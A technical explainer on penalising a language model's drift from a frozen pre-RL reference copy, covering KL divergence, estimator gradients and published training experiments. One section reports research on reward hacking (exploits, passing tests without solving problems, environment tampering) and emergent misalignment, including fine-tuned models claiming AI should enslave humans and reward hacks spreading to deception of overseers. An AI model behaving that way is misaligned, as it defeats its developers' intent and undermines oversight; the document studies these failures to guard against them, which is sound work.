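# Penalising deviation from a frozen pre-RL reference model: the standard KL penalty and penalties on a single behaviour

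## What the frozen copy is and what it is compared with

A reference penalty is a term in a language model's training objective that discourages the model from differing too much from an earlier version of itself. The earlier version is a saved copy whose weights stay fixed during training. The usual penalty compares the probabilities the two models assign to everything they might write. A narrower kind compares the models on one behaviour, such as how often each refuses a dangerous request.

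### Three stages of training

Developers build most chat models in three stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns in the same way from a much smaller set of example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used this sequence to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations for the supervised stage, rankings of competing answers to 33,000 prompts to train the scoring system, and 31,000 prompts without human labels for RL. The frozen copy is usually the model as it stood just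 before RL.

The model being trained is called the policy, written π. For a prompt x, it assigns a probability π(y | x) to each possible response y. A response sampled from it during training is called a rollout. The reward r(x, y) scores the response, and may come from a reward model (a second network trained on human preferences) or from a program that checks whether the answer is right.

The policy produces one token at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it. Software usually adds the logarithms of these probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. A three-token response whose tokens had probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2 has probability 0.09 and log-probability −2.41, the sum of the three token log-probabilities. The frozen copy can score the same response without generating anything,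 because the software can feed it the tokens and read off the probability it assigns to each. Computing the standard penalty takes little more than the difference between the policy's log-probabilities and the copy's.

### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution P lies from another, Q. Draw outcomes from P, take for each the logarithm of how much more probable it is under P than under Q, and average:

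$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when it is computed with natural logarithms. It is not a true distance, because swapping P and Q can change its value.

Take a dangerous request with only two possible outcomes, refusal and compliance. The reference model refuses with probability 0.9, and after some RL the policy refuses with probability 0.5. Then

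$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\tfrac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)=0.9\ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37$$

The gap would be wider if the reference model had been more likely to refuse. At a refusal probability of 0.999, the policy-first KL would be 2.76 nats and the reference-first KL 0.69. Policy-first KL grows without limit as the policy does more of something the reference model almost never did, while reference-first KL does so as the policy abandons something the reference model often did.

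RL penalties normally put the policy first. Lambert, in *Regularization*, a chapter of his textbook on learning from human feedback, calls this direction the reverse KL. It suits RL because the average runs over the policy's own samples, and the rollouts already supply those. (There are several ways to estimate it from samples, with different side effects.)

### Two saved copies, one of them temporary

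Besides the frozen reference, an RL run usually needs a saved copy of the model that produced the current batch of rollouts, and the two are easy to confuse. Generating text is slow, so developers want to make several updates from each batch, but after the first update the model in training is no longer the one that produced the batch. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, add that rollouts come from inference software whose arithmetic differs slightly from that of the training software, so there is a mismatch even before any update.

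*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard remedy, PPO. The algorithm keeps the policy that generated the batch, π_old, and divides each token's current probability by its probability under π_old. It also estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better the outcome was than expected. Clipping stops the objective from rewarding a further rise in the ratio above 1 + ε when the advantage is positive, or a further fall below 1 − ε when it is negative. A typical ε is 0.2. GRPO, introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps the clipping but drops PPO's separate network for predicting reward, and instead computes the advantage by comparing several responses to the same prompt.

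The GRPO objective has both copies in one line. Leaving out the averages over tokens and responses, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\!\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

where A_t is the advantage. The clipped part looks only at π_old and the KL part only at π_ref. Their schedules differ too. In the published algorithm π_old is overwritten at every training step, whereas π_ref changes only at the start of an outer round, which can contain many steps. In DeepSeekMath's own run the policy got a single update per batch, so the ratio was 1 (numerical mismatch aside) whenever the algorithm computed it, and clipping had nothing to cut. Only the KL term, with β = 0.04, was doing any restraining.

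Clipping cannot replace a reference penalty, because it limits each step relative to π_old, which is updated throughout training. Suppose a token starts at probability 0.50 and the reward keeps favouring it. With ε = 0.2, the incentive to raise its probability runs out at 0.60. The algorithm then saves a new π_old, so the next batch can raise the probability to 0.72, and the one after that to 0.86. Each step is within the limit, but the log-ratio to the reference model, where the token's probability is still 0.50, grows from 0.18 to 0.36 to 0.55.

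Even the single step has no hard limit, because clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further but does not stop updates for other tokens from moving it through shared weights. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) make this point in *OR Else* and write that the two copies "serve different purposes". They also replaced clipping with a smoother rule in a one-billion-parameter model, but in their GRPO runs this did not consistently reduce movement away from the rollout policy. The experiment was small, with three seeds per method, but its result agrees with the arithmetic.

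The terminology is inconsistent. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) uses "reference policy" for π_ref in its list of symbols and for π_old a few lines later. The original PPO paper also has a "KL penalty", but it is measured against π_old. Schulman and colleagues tried it as an alternative to clipping, and on seven simulated robotics tasks its best normalised score was 0.74, against 0.82 for clipping. That result has no bearing on whether to penalise distance from a model saved before RL. A reviewer who sees "KL penalty" in a training report should check the subscript to see which model the penalty is measured against. The name "reference model" is best kept for the copy from before RL, because only that copy records how the model behaved before the reward began to affect it.

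### The general form of a reference penalty

Lambert writes the regularised RL objective as reward minus a coefficient times a regularisation term. When that term compares the policy with a reference model, defining the penalty means choosing what to measure on both models, how to compute a distance between the two measurements, and how strongly to penalise that distance.

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\text{strength}\times d\big(m(\pi),\,m(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

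In the standard case, the full-distribution KL penalty, m is the whole distribution over responses, d is the KL divergence, and the strength is β. In a targeted penalty, m is a single behavioural signal, a number that stands for one behaviour, and the strength is λ. The readout is the tool that produces this number, such as a classifier run over responses, a probe on the network's internal activations, or a set of test prompts. The drift is the signal's value in the policy minus its value in the reference model, and d can be as simple as the drift squared. In the refusal example, the drift is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4.

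The same form applies to supervised fine-tuning, except that training minimises a task loss instead of maximising a reward. This matters because much of the evidence on targeted penalties comes from supervised training.

Adding a third outcome shows what the choice of m changes. Suppose the reference model answers the dangerous request with a curt refusal 45% of the time, a polite refusal 45% of the time, and compliance 10% of the time. Training moves the policy to 5%, 85% and 10%, so it is more often polite but refuses exactly as often as before. The KL divergence is still 0.43 nats, not far below the 0.51 nats for the model that lost almost half its refusals. A targeted penalty on refusal probability ignores the shift from curt to polite refusals but penalises the lost refusals. It would also ignore invented citations, because m does not measure them.

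### Where the penalty came from

KL control began as a branch of optimal control theory in which an agent maximises reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to networks that generate sequences. They trained a recurrent network on melodies, kept a fixed copy, and used RL to train a second network to follow rules of music theory, with a penalty on its KL divergence from the copy. The rules describe only part of what makes a tune good, and the penalty was meant to preserve what the network had learned from data that the rules left out. They did the same with text strings that encode drug-like molecules. They also note that Ψ-learning, an earlier method they built on, instead used the previous iteration's policy as its prior.

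Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to a pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. The policy started as an exact copy of the reference model, and each response earned

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues used it to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy producing text that the reward model could score meaningfully, since the reward model had learned from text like the reference model's. In tasks where people judged only the style of a continuation, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic. To compare runs fairly, they often adjusted β during training to reach a chosen divergence, 10 nats for cheerful continuations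 and 6 for vividly descriptive ones, over passages of about 24 tokens.

With InstructGPT the reference model became the supervised fine-tuned model, and Ouyang and colleagues gave one main reason for the penalty, which was to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. It did not preserve everything. Their RL models did worse than GPT-3 on several public language benchmarks even with the penalty on, and they mixed pretraining updates into the RL to recover most of the loss. (GPT-3 is one stage earlier than the reference model, so some of that loss may date from supervised fine-tuning.)

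According to Lambert, most implementations of RL from human feedback still use a KL penalty against a reference model as of 2026. Recipes for reasoning and tool use have been dropping it. *Lecture 10* lists GLM-5 and the Kimi K2 and K3 models among those trained without one. Their rewards come largely from automatic checks, which Lambert considers much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. In long tool-using episodes, training breaks because of drift from the rollout policy, the temporary copy that generates the episodes, so these developers are currently more concerned with that copy than with the frozen one. Their training therefore has no explicit anchor to the pre-RL model's behaviour.

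### Reward hacking and emergent misalignment

Two harms are the most common reasons for wanting such an anchor. The first is reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, distinguishes several forms of it: exploiting flaws in a learned reward model, passing the visible tests without solving the problem, tampering with the environment that runs the code, and neglecting whatever the score leaves out. It warns against combining them into one rate. Its evidence on RL in particular is a comparison from the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests models that can use tools. DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, an RL-trained model from the same family, used them in 13.9%. The comparison covers only one model family under one protocol, so the ratio may not hold for other models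 or protocols.

KL penalties have long been a standard defence against reward hacking, and *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) lists them alongside better reward models and corrections for known artefacts such as length. But they do not always prevent it. Ziegler and colleagues applied the penalty throughout training, yet their main summarisers copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, probably in part because copying is quick to check. The copied summaries were mostly accurate, so this is a mild case of reward hacking.

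Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security holes. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, to 20% of a set of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it. Stopping training early looked unlikely to fix the problem, because in a smaller open model the signs of misalignment kept growing while skill at the task was still improving.

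All of that was supervised fine-tuning. The link to RL comes from a 2025 Anthropic experiment, which was the starting point for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). According to that paper, models that discovered reward hacks during RL on Anthropic's production coding tasks went on to behave badly elsewhere. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also treats local shortcuts as a possible source of wider misalignment, including deception of overseers. If that is right, a penalty that prevents the hack may also prevent some of the wider misalignment, while a penalty aimed at one symptom of that misalignment leaves the reward for the hack unchanged.

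## How the standard KL penalty works

The full-distribution KL penalty enters the training objective as a subtraction from the expected reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[\,r(x,y)\,]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Training maximises the average of J over the training prompts. The policy that exactly maximises this average has a short formula, so a designer can calculate that policy for a given reward and β before starting a run.

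### The policy that maximises the objective

The derivation takes a few lines, and GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, give it in full. Leave out the prompt x to keep the notation short, and write both terms as a single sum over responses:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big]=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

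The last denominator is positive for every response the reference model can produce, but its values do not sum to 1. Dividing by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

Z does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when π = π*. Every step of training with the penalty therefore moves the policy towards π*, though a real run may stop well short of it.

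Each extra unit of reward multiplies a response's probability, relative to the alternatives, by e^(1/β). That factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 55 at β = 0.25 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. The effect depends only on the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward is the same as halving β. A β copied from another project is therefore of little use unless the rewards are on the same scale.

### Three responses at different penalty strengths

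Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses: an ordinary answer, a better answer that the reference model gives less often, and an exploit, meaning a response that hacks the reward.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.0006 |
| Better answer | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.003 |
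| Exploit | 0.01 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.996 |

At β = 1 the three unnormalised weights are 0.90, 0.09 × e ≈ 0.245 and 0.01 × e³ ≈ 0.201. Dividing by their sum, 1.346, gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.18 and 0.15, so the exploit is fifteen times as common as in the reference model. At β = 0.25 the exploit's multiplier is e¹² ≈ 163,000, and the policy produces almost nothing else. Lowering β from 1 to 0.25 raises the average reward from 0.63 to 2.99 and the KL divergence from 0.33 nats to 4.57, just under the 4.61 nats of a policy that produced only the exploit.

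The switch happens over a fairly narrow range of β. Two responses a and b are equally probable at the optimum when

$$\beta=\frac{r(b)-r(a)}{\ln\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)\big)}$$

By this condition, the exploit overtakes the better answer when β falls below 2/ln 9 ≈ 0.91, and overtakes the ordinary answer when β falls below 3/ln 90 ≈ 0.67. GX-Chen and colleagues checked the condition in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. One group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another had a reward of 1.0 and a reference log-probability of −5.95, so the predicted switch is at β ≈ 0.13. In the trained policy, the more likely of the two groups did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

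The formula does not distinguish an exploit from a rare but excellent answer, because both have high rewards and are improbable under the reference model. Lowering β makes both more common, and raising it makes both rarer.

### From whole responses to single tokens

The log-ratio between the two models splits into one term per token, just as a log-probability does. With h_t standing for the prompt and the tokens before position t,

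$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid h_t)}$$

Take the earlier three-token response, with policy probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.2, and suppose the reference model gives the same tokens 0.4, 0.9 and 0.05. The log-ratios are 0.22, 0 and 1.39, and they add up to 1.61, meaning the whole response is five times as probable under the policy. Averaging over the policy's rollouts gives the KL divergence of the whole response as a sum of next-token divergences:

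$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\Big]$$

Each of these terms compares the two models after text that the policy wrote. The total divergence grows with response length. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats over 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token, but 10 nats over a 1,000-token chain of thought is 0.01 nats per token. A reported KL is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

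### Three ways to estimate the divergence

Nobody can sum over every possible response. Even a single next-token divergence requires both models' probabilities for the full vocabulary, which Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, put at 130,000 to 260,000 tokens for modern models. Most training software therefore estimates the divergence from the tokens the policy happened to sample. With δ = π_ref(y)/π(y), the three common estimators are

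$$k_1=-\log\delta,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log\delta)^2,\qquad k_3=\delta-1-\log\delta$$

An estimator is unbiased if its average over samples equals the quantity it estimates. k1 and k3 are unbiased, but k2 is biased. k1 is the log-ratio whose average under the policy defines the KL. k3 adds δ − 1 to k1, which leaves the average unchanged because the mean of δ under the policy's own samples is Σ π(y) × π_ref(y)/π(y) = 1.

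In the earlier refusal example, where the reference model refuses with probability 0.9 and the policy with probability 0.5, the true KL is 0.51 nats. The k1 estimate is −0.59 for a sampled refusal and 1.61 for a sampled compliance. These average 0.51, but individual estimates vary widely and can be negative. The k3 estimates are 0.21 and 0.81, which also average 0.51 but have about a quarter of the spread. The k2 estimates average 0.73, which is too high.

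In *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trace k3's popularity to a 2020 note by John Schulman that recommended it as an estimator. They object that its variance is low only while the two models are close. If the reference model often does something the policy almost never does, δ can be very large on the rare occasions when the policy does it, and the variance can be infinite. Their larger objection is that training uses the gradient of the penalty, which is the direction in which it moves the weights, rather than the value of the KL, and a good estimate of the value can come with a bad gradient.

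### The gradient of each estimator

Suppose the penalty is a term in the loss, and the rollouts come from the current policy (on-policy sampling). The software treats the sampled responses as fixed data and differentiates k with respect to the weights. One identity does most of the work in what follows. Probabilities always sum to 1, so

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)=\nabla 1=0$$

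The gradient that the penalty is supposed to have is that of the reverse KL:

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y)\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big]$$

The "+1" disappears because of the identity. Differentiating the estimators gives the following averages.

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_1]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=0$$

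$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_2]=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\Big]=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k_3]=\mathbb{E}_\pi[(1-\delta)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]=-\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

So k1, an unbiased estimator of the value, exerts no pull towards the reference model when it sits in the loss. The reference model drops out of its gradient altogether, and only noise remains. The biased k2 has exactly the right gradient. k3 has the gradient of the forward KL, which puts the reference model first. (When software applies k3 token by token, this is a forward KL at each position, but the policy still writes the preceding text, so the sum is not the forward KL of whole responses.)

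The forward and reverse gradients agree while the policy is close to the reference model and differ more as it drifts away. Suppose the policy now produces an exploit with probability 0.99 that the reference model produced with probability 0.01. Each time the policy samples the exploit, the correct gradient pushes its probability down with a coefficient of log 99 ≈ 4.6, while k3 uses a coefficient of 1 − 0.01/0.99 ≈ 0.99. k3's coefficient never exceeds 1, however likely the exploit becomes, so k3 is weak against new exploits. For a response whose probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.001, the correct coefficient is −6.8 and k3's is −899, so a single rare sample can cause a very large update.

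### Why it matters whether the term is in the reward or the loss

The derivation so far assumed that the penalty was in the loss. InstructGPT and Ziegler and colleagues instead subtracted the log-ratio from the reward. The two placements are not interchangeable, because the average of k over the policy's samples depends on the weights in two ways. The weights affect the value of k for a given response, and they also affect which responses the policy samples. The product rule gives one term for each:

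$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[k]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\nabla k]}_{\text{k in the loss}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\pi[k\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]}_{\text{k in the reward}}$$

Automatic differentiation cannot compute gradients through the sampling step, so a penalty in the loss contributes only the left-hand term. A penalty in the reward contributes only the right-hand term, since the algorithm treats rewards as fixed numbers and makes low-scoring responses less probable.

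The table applies this to the refusal example. Its gradients are with respect to the refusal logit (the log-odds of refusing), and a negative gradient means the penalty pushes the refusal rate back up.

| Estimator | Average value (true KL 0.51) | Gradient when in the loss | Gradient when in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.51 | 0 | −0.55 (reverse KL) |
| k2 | 0.73 | −0.55 (reverse KL) | −0.28 |
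| k3 | 0.51 | −0.40 (forward KL) | −0.15 (reverse minus forward) |

Putting k3 in the reward has only a weak effect in this example, but in other cases it can push the policy away from the reference model. If training has lowered the refusal rate from 0.9 to 0.1, k3 is 5.8 for a sampled refusal and 1.3 for a sampled compliance. Subtracting k3 from the reward therefore penalises refusals more than compliance, which moves the refusal rate even further from the reference model's.

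Several changes can correct k3's gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues note in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) that adding an estimator to both the reward and the loss gives both terms of the product rule. Zhang and Ba get the same result inside the loss by multiplying k3 by the policy's probability divided by a copy of that probability that is treated as a constant during differentiation. This ratio always equals 1, so k3's value stays the same, but differentiating the ratio supplies the missing term and turns the forward-KL gradient into the reverse-KL gradient.

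All of this assumes that the samples come from the current policy π. When they come from π_old, the penalty must be weighted by the same ratio π/π_old that PPO applies to the reward. According to Liu and colleagues, a penalty in the reward gets this correction automatically, but implementations that put the penalty in the loss commonly leave it out.

### What happened when researchers trained with each version

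Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, with an automatic check of the final answer as the reward. For each problem, they sampled five responses on-policy, each up to 1,024 tokens long. They tried β values of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

With k1 in the loss, the Llama runs became unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was more robust but also became unstable at β = 1. (The paper's text is inconsistent with one of its captions about Qwen at β = 0.1.) This term has no effect on average, so the noise it adds probably caused the instability. Liu and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, at β = 0.5 and found that runs with k1 in the loss were almost indistinguishable from runs with no penalty. Both results fit the derivation, because a term that adds only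 noise may or may not harm training but cannot regularise it.

When Shah and colleagues put k3 in the reward, both of their models partly or completely collapsed at every β they tried. They attribute this to the bias and variance of the gradient. The bias can be large enough to reverse the sign, as in the refusal example.

The two remaining configurations, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss, trained stably. The comparison between them matters most because both are widely used. After 250 steps, Shah and colleagues tested the models on two mathematics tests and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. k1 in the reward did better throughout. For Qwen at β = 0.05, its average relative improvement over k3 in the loss was 6% on mathematics and 19% on science. For Llama, the improvement was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science, so the results do not show that the correct gradient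 generally helps most on unfamiliar tasks.

A shorter run of 150 steps at β = 0.1 included the repaired versions, which put the estimator in both the reward and the loss. Every configuration with an unbiased gradient performed better than putting k3 in the loss alone. Putting k1 in the reward gave the best results on mathematics, and putting k3 in both the reward and the loss gave the best results on science.

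It is less clear why the correct gradient gives higher accuracy. Shah and colleagues measured the forward KL from the reference model and the entropy of the policy (a measure of how varied its outputs are). Forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as one would expect, and entropy was lower with k1 in the reward, but they write that neither observation explains the gap in accuracy. The same β also gives a penalty of different effective strength in the two configurations, so comparing them at equal β doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty's direction. Smaller values of β gave higher accuracy in both configurations. In a separate test on predicting the inputs and outputs of code, with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and β = 0.1 for the penalised runs, using no penalty worked best.

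The penalty was more useful when the rollouts were stale. In asynchronous training, one set of machines generates rollouts while another updates the model, so the rollouts always come from an earlier version of the model. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct this way on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number, with β = 0.005 and three levels of staleness. Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with k1 in the loss, k3 in the reward, or no penalty. They saw the same pattern with Qwen2.5-7B on MATH.

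These experiments measured accuracy and stability, but not whether the models kept refusing dangerous requests or admitting shortcuts. They are therefore evidence about which implementation optimises well, but only indirect evidence about which one preserves behaviour.

Liu and colleagues come closer to answering that question by comparing k2 and k3 as loss terms. With k2, the policy's probabilities stayed closer to the reference model's, rewards and response lengths were steadier, and entropy was slightly higher. These results would be expected from k2's stronger pull at high probabilities.

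### Whether a token should answer for what follows it

Zhang and Ba disagree with the recommendation to put k1 in the reward. The gradient of the KL over whole responses multiplies ∇log π(y_t) by the sum of the log-ratios from token t to the end of the response, while the token-level alternative multiplies it by the log-ratio at token t alone.

Suppose a compliant answer to a dangerous request begins with "Sure". The policy may assign that word only slightly more probability than the reference model does, then diverge greatly afterwards. The whole-response gradient discourages "Sure" because of the divergence that follows, while the token-level gradient discourages only the words where the divergence occurs. The whole-response gradient is the true gradient of the objective, but in a long chain of thought it penalises an early token for thousands of later log-ratios, most of which have little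 to do with that token, and this makes the estimate noisy.

In Zhang and Ba's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to answer questions with a search engine. WARP, an earlier method with a whole-response KL, averaged 10.6% across seven datasets. Ordinary GRPO reached 31.2%, and GRPO with a token-level KL to a slowly moving average of the policy's weights reached 34.8%. WARP is a separate algorithm, so the form of the KL may not be the only reason for its lower score. But the argument about noise is sound, and it may explain why the two sets of results differ, since Shah and colleagues' on-policy mathematics runs used fairly short responses.

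k2 in the loss matches k1 in the reward only if each treats the response as a single unit, as Liu and colleagues do in their proof. k2 applied token by token gives the token-level gradient. Anyone reviewing a run therefore needs to know the estimator, where it is placed and the level at which it applies, as well as β. The settings file usually lists these. In SkyRL, an open-source training library, the configuration that Shah and colleagues recommend requires setting the estimator type to k1 and turning on the option to use KL in the reward.

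### Reverse and forward KL as penalties

k3's accidental forward KL raises the question of which direction a designer should want. Textbooks describe reverse KL as mode-seeking and forward KL as mass-covering. Fit a single bell curve to data with two peaks, and minimising the reverse KL puts the curve over one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it across both. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the difference arises because a single bell curve cannot match two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to match both, and then either direction has the same minimum.

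The textbook picture also concerns the divergence from a target, and the reference model is not the target of the training. When the penalty on distance from the reference model is a forward KL, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*_{\text{fwd}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example at β = 1, Λ is about 3.015 and the probabilities are 0.30 for the ordinary answer, 0.04 for the better answer and 0.66 for the exploit. The reverse penalty held the exploit to 0.15. At β = 0.25 the forward penalty gives the exploit 0.91 and the reverse penalty 0.996.

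As the penalty weakens, the exploit appears sooner with forward KL than with reverse KL, but forward KL preserves more of the ordinary answer once the penalty is weak. Forward KL mainly penalises the loss of old behaviour and depends little on what replaces it. In this example, reverse KL protects better against new bad behaviour at moderate penalty strengths.

In Zhang and Ba's search experiments, scores averaged 42.3% with forward KL and 36.4% with reverse KL. They calculated the divergence over the most probable tokens instead of from one sample. The forward runs also kept a higher entropy for most of training. Adding a term that moved probability from the most likely tokens to the rest raised the reverse KL score to 42.5%, so its lower score seems to have come from lost variety. These runs used the moving anchor, and the scores measure correct answers, so they do not show which direction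 better keeps a model close to its original behaviour.

### The argument that the objective itself reduces diversity

Models often give less varied answers after RL, a change known as mode collapse. One might blame poor exploration or a badly tuned algorithm. In the version of their paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the objective itself is at fault and that perfect optimisation would give the same result. Their argument rests on the ratio between the probabilities of two responses a and b at the optimum, in which Z cancels:

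$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\times e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally probable under the reference model but their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimal policy at β = 0.001, a common setting, is about 10⁴³ times as likely to produce the higher-scoring one. A reward model can easily give scores 0.1 apart to two answers that people would consider equally good.

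If the rewards are equal, as when a program marks every correct answer 1, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio stays what it was in the reference model, whatever the value of β. A correct answer that was nine times rarer than another correct answer in the reference model is still nine times rarer at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure of diversity too, though a milder one, because the optimum keeps the imbalance without making it worse.

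In their language model experiments, the outputs were more lopsided than the inherited imbalance would suggest. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the base model already favoured. The optimum explains a lean towards 1, but a policy at the optimum would still sometimes produce 2 if the base model did. Runs that settled on 2 are even harder to explain, so something in the training process must be adding to the effect.

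*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising expected reward, with the KL term only opposing it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's probability of producing that outcome, so that the policy learns to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) shows that even when a model could represent all of the target's outcomes, minimising a reverse KL can move probability onto a subset of them within a few gradient steps, which would affect any run that stops early.

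Two papers still attribute the collapse to reverse KL. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that, with right-or-wrong rewards, reverse KL drives the collapse when the policy cannot represent its target exactly. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes an approximate forward KL towards the distribution that the rewards define. These papers conflict with GX-Chen and colleagues less than they seem to. GX-Chen and colleagues deny that a forward penalty towards the reference model guarantees diversity, whereas these two papers change the divergence from the target, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* does so for a policy that cannot reach it.

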